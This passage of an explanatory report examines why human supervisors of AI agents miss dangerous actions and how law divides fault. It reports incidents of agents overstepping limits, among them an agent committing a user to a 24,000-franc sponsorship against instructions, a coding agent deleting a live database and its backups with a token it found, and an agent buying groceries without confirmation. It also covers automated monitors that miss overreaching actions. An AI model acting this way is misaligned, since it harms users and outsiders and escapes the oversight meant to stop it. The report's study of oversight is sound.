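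Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files, as the engineer's prompt did.

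People can be much more discriminating when a prompt explains what will happen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average, while allowing 94.1% of the actions the task required. Of these participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

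This is far better than 13.6%, but the two tests measured different things. Some of Yan's participants may have been happy for the assistant to add $12 of travel insurance, and allowing that would not be a failure of supervision. They also had good reason to stay suspicious, since seven of the 18 actions were unrequested.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it doesn't depend on how long someone has been watching, and it occurs even when people can look for as long as they like.

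Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, demonstrated the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

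Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways. The second was obviously an experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on it. If anything, that should have made the radiologists less careful, yet they found more cancers. Extreme rarity can have a much larger effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

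The usual explanation is that people are reluctant to report a signal, which may also contribute to the vigilance decrement. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis covering 29 publications, describes how feedback can strengthen this reluctance when people keep learning that they were right to report nothing. A supervisor gets similar feedback each time they approve a command and nothing bad happens.

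Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in the majority of the analyses. However, participants received no feedback on their answers, so they may have had little chance to develop the habit that Caruso and colleagues describe. Both mind wandering and that habit could easily affect a supervisor approving routine commands.

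### Checking finished work

People also miss errors that are common, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are statements that test whether code has behaved correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct ones accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing, and they were equally confident about both. Adding plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor explanations made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

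Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested something closer to ordinary supervision of a coding agent. Each of 36 programmers used an agent for six short tasks, and in two of those tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The programmers had the written requirements and could run their own tests, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

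In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmer did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often it was the wrong kind, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks, the programmer's checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those the programmer didn't recognise what it meant. So a log that shows a supervisor running tests doesn't prove that the review was adequate. The programmers who fixed defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading, so a log that shows little activity doesn't prove neglect.

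Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Visible failures also helped. Participants readily identified faulty code when the supplied tests failed, and they fixed half of the hidden defects that came in the next task. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in that group, so the drop is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a single success can restore misplaced trust.

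Supervisors of agents that browse the web have similar trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. In one, people judged whether an agent had answered a question correctly, using different summaries of its work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the list, they also accepted every correct answer. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. Participants found errors faster with a new interface built around the list, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

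Doctors who receive AI advice face a slightly different problem, because it can influence their own judgment. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

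Despite such results, doctors may still do better with AI than without it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another review, describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance even though they followed its wrong suggestions on hard cases. A lawsuit will concern one of the hard cases, and the court may never hear about the errors the same doctor avoided while using the software.

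### What might help supervisors catch more

The obvious remedy is to reduce the number of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending them every action can be less safe than sending only some. The paper's result doesn't come from an experiment on people, but it is consistent with the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study.

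The choice of which prompts to remove also matters. Yan had a second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, so most of the harm still went through a human.

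One advantage of reviewing whole plans is that people seem willing to give them attention. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can also go wrong in execution. The engineer would have approved a plan to delete old test files, and the agent would still have picked the wrong folder. Plan review is therefore better at catching misunderstandings about the goal than mistakes in carrying out the plan.

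Employers could also plant test errors. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images and tells screeners afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students searching for letters. In one experiment, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, when all the planted targets were of one type, people got no better at finding the other type. An employer would therefore need to plant errors like those the agent makes, which is difficult if nobody has seen them yet.

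Other evidence on planted errors is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect. Only short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback, increased detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no more effective than having two people read each mammogram. Double reading is a demanding comparison, though, since few firms would pay two engineers to read every command.

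Automated screening with human escalation looks more promising. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous, a person approving each one by hand has to read 1,000 prompts. Anthropic reports that its automated check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and catches 83% of real overreaching ones. If the check sent everything it blocked to a person, that person would see about five prompts, and on average about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. Boredom and the rarity of dangerous actions should then be much smaller problems.

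People may approve a dangerous action even after a model has flagged it. A third group in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that an AI model had escalated, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the people who reviewed all 18 actions. Some of the approvals may have reflected what participants wanted, and a session of 18 prompts is too short to show much benefit from reducing fatigue. When an action could do irreversible damage, it seems safer to block it and let the agent look for another way to do the job before asking a person to overrule the block. Anthropic's system normally works this way. But the supervisor still never sees the dangerous actions that the automated check allows. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, who could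 have corrected the mistake if asked.

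## How do existing fault rules apply to someone overseeing a software agent?

Software agents have already caused losses much like the one in the invented case. Courts would divide such losses under the ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and contracts. The supervisor's liability under those rules depends mostly on what he or she authorised, could see and could have stopped.

### A sponsorship, a database and a legal brief

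Sebastian Heyneman authorised his agent to contact people and negotiate, and while he slept it committed him to a sponsorship at Davos. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, agreeing to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) went against his instructions. He saw none of the conversation and couldn't have interrupted it. If he was careless, it was earlier, when he let the agent run overnight and send messages without checking with him. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the tool, recommends letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to ask before sending one. A court might consider whether the tool was set up that way by default.

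PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. A supervisor could probably have done nothing once the agent had sent the request.

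It is less clear what PocketOS had authorised. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials when it used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realised how much the token allowed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more weight on the company's decision to let the agent work on live systems instead of a test copy, which Freedom of the Press Foundation also treats as part of the cause. Both accounts could be true, since PocketOS may not have meant to permit the deletion even though somebody had left a powerful token where an agent could find it. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures", and Railway would be an obvious extra defendant because its system let one request destroy the backups too. The Verge warns that some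 details come from the chatbot's own account, and reports that the data was eventually recovered.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal case in New York, involved a chatbot instead of an agent. As Yao recounts, lawyers opposing a motion to dismiss filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had far more control than Heyneman or PocketOS, because nothing could reach the court unless they filed it, and they could have looked up every case first. They kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the cases existed. The court found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and sanctioned them. Sanctions punish misconduct by lawyers, so the judge had no reason to consider whether OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, deserved a share of the blame.

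The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* describes another case, in which a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices. The agent reportedly spent $31.43 on a delivery without asking for confirmation, although OpenAI had said that it required confirmation before purchases, so the user had no chance to intervene. OpenAI acknowledged the failure. The user does not seem to have done anything wrong, unless relying on a developer's stated safeguard is itself careless.

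### Yao's framework

Yao proposes sorting these cases by how the human's plan relates to the agent's. The framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when, among other things, they share an intention, adjust to each other and have plans that fit together. Yao doesn't think AI systems can really do this, but agents imitate it well enough that users relax their oversight. A court should therefore ask where the agent's actions departed from what the user authorised.

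| Relationship | Example | Legal analogy | Who tends to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the human controls each step | A text editor | A defective product or inadequate warning | The developer, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning: the human sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it | The Davos sponsorship | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the method |
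| Joint planning: the AI advises and the human acts | *Mata v. Avianca* | A professional relying on a consultant | The professional, if the system made clear that its answers needed checking |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer |

Under the contractor analogy, liability depends on who controls the work. Someone who hires a builder and lets them choose the method is generally not liable for the builder's negligence, while an employer who directs the work is. Under the consultant analogy, a doctor has to question obviously bad advice from a radiologist, but a consultant who hides doubts may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. The analogy for drift comes from the old distinction between a "detour", where a delivery driver makes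 a small diversion while still doing the employer's work, and a "frolic", where the driver goes off on a private errand. The employer is liable for the driver's negligence on a detour but not on a frolic.

Yao would have courts classify a harmful step by asking whether the human set an overall objective, whether a chain of subgoals or actions connects that objective to the harm, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. Irreversible actions and actions that affect outsiders would cross such a boundary. One incident can include several kinds of step. For example, the agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer began by following its operator's general instructions to find bugs and blog about its work, but moved towards drift when it wrote the attack.

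The analogies to contractors and employees are incomplete because a victim can sue a negligent contractor or a straying employee, but not an AI agent. Yao holds the developer liable in the agent's place, which may well be good policy, but it doesn't follow from contractor law. Yao also concludes that the user's liability disappears completely once the agent drifts, and the frolic analogy doesn't fully support this. An employee's frolic ends the employer's liability for the employee's conduct, but an employer who watches a driver head the wrong way for an hour and does nothing may still have been negligent. Yao's conclusion is sensible for a vulnerable person talking to a companion chatbot, but too generous to a paid supervisor who had plenty of time to notice the drift.

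Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat a system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for care. They then map the causal links between the system and the people around it. This method could help when an agent starts other agents that the supervisor never sees. In one of their examples, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent deploys several more agents that copy protected material. Ramakrishnan's objection, that a court should judge people's conduct and not the software's, applies here too. Mukherjee and Chang partly answer it by describing their method as a way to find the human choices behind the system's behaviour.

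### The engineer who clicked "approve"

In the invented case, the engineer told the agent to delete old test files. The agent deleted the client's live records in a mistaken attempt to do this, so under Yao's questions, the deletion would count as joint planning rather than drift. The firm had given the agent access to the folder. The deletion couldn't be undone because nobody had a copy, and it hurt an outsider, but the agent did ask for confirmation.

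Under the contractor analogy, the engineer's liability depends on whether he or she knowingly approved the method. The prompt displayed the whole command, and a trained engineer could have read it. But Yao also expects an agent to describe a high-risk action before asking for confirmation, and the command was a poor description because it didn't mention the live records it would destroy. Both the engineer and the developer would probably bear some of the fault.

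The framework doesn't determine how much fault each party bears. It is just as compatible with 10% on the developer and 50% on the engineer as with the earlier assumption of 35% and 25%. Under several liability, the developer would pay $250,000 less with the 10/50 split. That split would also make the firm jointly liable for the whole $900,000 in a state with a 60% threshold, because its own 30% and the engineer's 50% add up to 80%.

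Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that users may get into the habit of confirming whatever they see. The second problem is serious because many testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. If most people would click through a prompt, the click is weak evidence that this engineer understood it.

Yao also suggests that knowingly putting an agent into an autonomous mode may increase the user's share of the fault. This is reasonable when the mode removes the only check on the agent, but much less so when it replaces a person who approves nearly everything with an automated check that catches more. In that case, the user would bear more fault for a choice that made harm less likely.

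### What the records can prove

Yao's main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, actions, approvals and changes to the system. In the engineer's case, it could show what the prompt displayed, how many prompts came before it and how long the engineer took to answer. An approval after half a second would be damaging, but one after 40 seconds could mean that the engineer read the command carefully and misunderstood it, or was talking to a colleague.

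The company that keeps the log is often a likely defendant, as Tesla was in *Benavides*. When logs are missing or selective, Yao would let courts draw an adverse inference, treat the logs as evidence of a defective design, or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled them. These remedies would help supervisors, who rarely decide what a product records.

Even complete logs may not settle a dispute when several companies are involved. Fortune (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Fortune describes the AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, as a step towards addressing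 the problem.

### The English statement on AI harms

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its statement on liability for AI harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the earlier draft had not considered contributory negligence. In the final text, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce finds "no reason in principle" why the defence can't apply, particularly when the victim was using AI commercially. Its two examples of negligence by the victim are ignoring a system's instructions or warnings and "failing to intervene when errors first emerged".

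The word "first" helps supervisors, because it implies that they had errors to notice and some time to act. An engineer who saw the agent confuse two folders at ten o'clock and kept approving its commands until noon would fit the example well. PocketOS would not, if the first visible error was the deletion itself. The panel also stresses that contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability", so a developer at fault can't use it to avoid liability entirely.

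The defence concerns only the victim's own fault, so the engineer's carelessness wouldn't reduce the client's damages. It would affect only how much the firm, the engineer and the developer could recover from one another afterwards.

Private users are less likely than businesses to lose part of their damages, but they aren't exempt. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the panel's example of a motorist whose AI system suggests a route over soft, tidal sands. If the motorist knows the likely danger and drives across anyway, a court could reasonably reduce the claim for recovering the car. The motorist's decision is easy because the hazard is visible and understood, but most private users of software agents know much less about what can go wrong. Heyneman falls somewhere between a private user and a business, as the founder of a tiny company who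 was using the agent to promote it.

Supervision also affects whether the developer or deployer is liable at all. The panel considers them highly likely to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons, the panel thinks much will depend on the system's capabilities, limitations and autonomy, and on the supervision that someone "exercised or should have" exercised over it.

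A developer could use this to argue that it reasonably expected a competent engineer to read each command. But it is also foreseeable that engineers will stop reading, and a developer that has published figures showing that its users accept nearly every prompt would have trouble arguing that careless approval surprised it. Makers of general-purpose models have a better argument when another firm has used the model in a way they couldn't have anticipated. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the panel considers these makers less exposed than developers of narrowly targeted applications.

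Causation may also be disputed, because the engineer might have misunderstood the command even if they had read it properly. In Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the panel expects experts to investigate an AI system's actions by rerunning prompts under varied conditions. An expert could test the human side in a similar way, by showing other engineers the same prompt after the same number of harmless ones.

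An employer isn't vicariously liable for an AI system as it would be for an employee, but some organisations owe duties that they can't delegate. The panel gives the example of an NHS trust, which can't avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer of a defective diagnostic tool. Mills & Reeve explain that the trust would have to pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the developer.

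Professionals who use AI remain responsible for checking it. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT's examples of negligence include failing to supervise AI or verify its output, and that its statement discusses lawyers who filed made-up cases, as in *Mata*. A professional may also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

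In England, unlike in America, strict liability for defective products currently covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. This helps developers of coding agents, which are pure software, because the client would have to prove that the developer was negligent. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the rule.

The statement doesn't bind any court and includes a warning not to rely on it in particular circumstances. It will probably still be influential, since courts have often cited the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* But the statement leaves out questions about how AI systems form contracts, so an English court could not determine from it whether someone in Heyneman's position owed the 24,000 francs.

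### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Its text, in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who "used" an AI system, so it covers supervisors as well as companies. Neither an engineer supervising an agent nor the agent's developer could use this defence.

Defendants can still blame each other under California's AB 316, which expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that the bill might exclude such evidence. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that defendants could still rebut the plaintiff's case in the usual ways. The committee also knew of no defendant who had succeeded by arguing that the AI acted autonomously,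 so the law may not change many outcomes. Its main effect on apportionment is probably to stop juries from assigning part of the fault to the software, which would leave the victim to bear that part of the loss.

Colorado has gone further in dividing fault between companies, but only for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lawsuits over important decisions, such as whom to hire, that automated technology has materially influenced. The court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's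 x.AI delays it.

Suppose a recruiter routinely confirms an AI tool's rejections without reading the applications, and the tool turns out to discriminate. The Colorado provision names developers and deployers but not the recruiter, whose carelessness would presumably count towards the employer's share. The provision has no rule for weighing the tool's bias against the recruiter's inattention, so the court would still have to use its judgment. It also doesn't create any new joint and several liability, or reduce the rejected applicant's damages where existing law wouldn't. The provision would not apply to the deleted records.

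### How contracts move the loss

Many of these disputes will depend more on the contract than on anyone's percentage of fault. Enyo Law reports that the English panel expects contracts to remain the main way to allocate liability among the companies that supply and use an AI system. The terms that matter most are warranties (promises about what the product will do), indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses), and liability caps.

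Suppose the software firm's contract caps what it can recover from the agent's developer at $20,000. The client sues the firm in a state with full joint liability and collects $900,000. The firm could normally recover $350,000 of this from the developer. If the cap covers such claims, the firm gets only $20,000, and a developer with 35% of the fault pays just over 2% of what the client collected.

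An indemnity could shift even more of the loss to the firm. If the firm has promised to reimburse the developer for claims arising from the firm's use of the agent, it may ultimately pay the $350,000 that a client collects from the developer. The firm would then bear everyone's share of the loss, although the jury's percentages would stay the same.

A private user can lose money in the same way without a court considering fault. If a company's terms make users responsible for whatever an agent does through their accounts, the company can cite that clause when a user complains. Business customers can negotiate such terms, at least in principle, but an individual who signs up online usually has to accept them or go without the product.

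A contract between the developer and the firm doesn't normally bind the client. In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A business can generally exclude liability for other losses caused by its negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. Consumers have separate protection against unfair terms.

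Colorado's new provision is stricter but narrow. It voids any contract term that makes a developer or deployer cover damages for the other's part in unlawful discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer that met its own duties under the law but whose customer used the system in ways the developer never intended. Developers and deployers can still buy insurance.

Yao argues for a further limit on consent. A user who lets an agent "send replies autonomously" has accepted some risk, but shouldn't be taken to have agreed to defamatory claims about a stranger. The same reasoning would help a user who let an agent negotiate meetings and was left with a large bill. But this is a proposal for how courts should treat consent, and a company with a broadly worded contract would dispute it.

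### No percentages yet

No court appears to have divided fault between the supervisor of a software agent and its developer yet. Whittaker writes that very few cases about AI liability of any kind have reached the courts. The losses in the best-known incidents may have been too small to justify a trial. Heyneman paid about $4,600, the Operator user lost $31.43, and PocketOS got its data back.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal decision, comes fairly close, although it involved a chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It also argued that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected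 both arguments and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Moffatt was a customer and nobody had asked him to supervise the chatbot, so the decision offers little guidance about an engineer whose job included reading the command.

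## Whom do people blame when both the human and the machine err?

In experiments, people usually blame a human supervisor more than the machine when both fail to prevent a car crash, mainly because they judge the machine more leniently. But they tend to blame an AI system more than its user when the system chose the harmful method itself.

Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame. The term "moral crumple zone" compares this operator to the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology instead.

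One of Elish's main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

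Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. The stall warning made things worse. It stopped when the plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and restarted whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not on this plane.

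Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The operators also made real mistakes, and the public might have blamed them just as much if they had been working with people instead of machines. An experiment can separate these explanations by describing the same mistakes and changing only who made them.

### Two drivers, two mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018; final version 2020) studied blame in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* using imaginary cars with two drivers. One driver controlled the car, while the other monitored and was supposed to correct any mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine, which made four kinds of car. The one with a machine driving and a human monitoring resembles a Tesla on Autopilot.

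The researchers assigned each of 786 Americans to one kind of car. In the most relevant story, the first driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the second didn't swerve, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

| Who was driving, and who was monitoring | Score for the one driving | Score for the one monitoring |
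|---|---:|---:|
| Human driving, human monitoring | 74 | 74 |
| Machine driving, human monitoring | 57 | 73 |
| Human driving, machine monitoring | 78 | 53 |
| Machine driving, machine monitoring | 68 | 69 |

The human who monitored a machine scored about 16 points more than the machine did, because participants were lenient towards the machine. It scored 57 when a human monitored it and 68 when another machine did, although it made the same mistake both times. Participants weren't especially harsh on the human, who scored almost the same as someone monitoring another human.

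A second study, of 779 people, compared the shared cars with ordinary and fully autonomous ones. A machine driving alone received a blame score of 76 for hitting the pedestrian, while a machine with a human supervisor received about 60. The supervisor received 70, compared with 76 for the driver of an ordinary car, so having the machine drive apparently did little to reduce the human's blame.

A participant could give both drivers 100, so these scores aren't fault shares. As a rough conversion, the supervisor's 73 is 56% of the combined score of 130 (73 plus 57). Two humans or two machines would have split the fault about evenly. A shift of six percentage points is modest, worth $60,000 on a $1,000,000 loss, but it could prevent a supervisor who was suing the manufacturer from recovering anything where the law bars recovery at 50% or 51% fault.

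The machine had no such advantage when it alone made a mistake. In another story, the car was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. A machine that did this scored 84, and a human who overrode a machine's safe course scored 87. Participants also rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the leniency. In a third study, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the scores for humans and machines did not differ significantly. Awad and colleagues do not settle why people blame the machine less when both drivers have clearly erred.

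### When the supervisor was less able to act

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, pointed out that earlier studies had not considered whether the driver could have prevented the crash. They recruited 250 people with driving licences, 12 of whom failed the attention checks. In every version of their story, a car drove itself successfully for a long time, met an unknown situation and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not, and the car crashed. The driver had been paying full attention in one version, and in the others had been distracted for a shorter or longer time by the car's entertainment system or by daydreaming.

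Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over. But they still rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones on a 100-point scale, and they didn't shift any responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. They held daydreamers about as responsible as drivers who had decided to look for a podcast or read the news. In all these situations, participants held the driver mainly responsible.

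This is probably the best experimental evidence for Elish's idea, although part of it has a simpler explanation. Someone who chooses to read the news for several minutes makes themselves less able to take over, so it would be odd to blame them less than someone who only glanced away. The attentive driver and the daydreamer are better tests because neither chose to stop watching, and participants still put most of the responsibility on them.

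People who supervise the technology themselves may also be slow to shift responsibility to it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Some could choose from six possible actions each time, while an AI system restricted others to four, two or one. Participants with a single option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than participants with all six did.

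### When the machine drives alone

Other experiments seem to contradict these. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, in which people blamed machines more than humans for the same driving mistakes. Each participant read several stories, either all about human drivers or all about machines. Each car had only one driver, so participants could not excuse the machine by blaming a careless supervisor.

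The results are therefore compatible, since people can hold a machine to a high standard when it drives alone and still blame it less when a human should have corrected it. Franklin and colleagues found that participants expected more mistakes from machines and blamed them more anyway, which might mean that people want machines to drive better than humans before allowing them on the road. However, Awad and colleagues found no difference between a human and a machine driving alone. The gap in Franklin and colleagues' study was small, so the choice of crash stories could account for it. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports a similar bias in dilemmas, where people judged human drivers' actions more morally permissible than those of autonomous vehicles.

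The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more than the type of driver did. In the second study, participants gave drivers an average of about 73 points of blame for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. This could help a supervisor who can show that taking over was hard. But while people can easily imagine why a complicated junction is difficult, they may find it harder to imagine why watching a car drive perfectly for an hour is difficult too.

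### When an agent chooses its own method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When a user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants gave the user an average of 87 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47. When the user told it only to make money and the AI decided to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. These ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal.

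Participants thus cared a great deal about who had chosen the crime. They were also harsher on humans than on AI systems in the same role. In a version with the roles reversed, an AI told a human to make money, and the human decided to hack. The human scored 94, 20 points more than the AI that had made the same decision. The AI that gave the instruction scored 26, about half as much as the human who had given the same instruction.

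For driving mistakes, people judged the machine slightly more harshly. Intention may explain the difference. A person who hacks a bank presumably means to and could have refused, whereas a driving mistake involves no bad intention, whether a person or a machine makes it. A supervisor who misses a dangerous command is more like a careless driver than a hacker.

Participants also blamed the user less when the story included more parties. In one experiment, the user left the AI unsupervised, but its developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants blamed this user less than the one in the earlier version, which didn't mention a developer. In another, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plans and a tool that carried them out. The user's average blame score fell from 50 to 28, even though participants rated each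 party separately and the scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

These comparisons are between separate studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, they suggest that people don't always blame the nearest human. They also suggest a tactic for a supervisor's lawyer, which is to describe in detail each company and component that helped cause the harm. The tactic might not work as well for the engineer in the invented case, because the engineer approved the harmful command, while the user in these stories never approved the hacking.

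### Taking the AI off the verdict form

A real jury can't assign a share of fault to software, so a juror who blames the AI must place that blame elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues tested where it goes using 199 American mock jurors, who first learned simplified legal tests for carelessness, causation and foreseeability.

Each participant then judged two of four cases, all involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a man used AI and other software to imitate an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In another, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital. In a third, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers, and the author lost a book deal.

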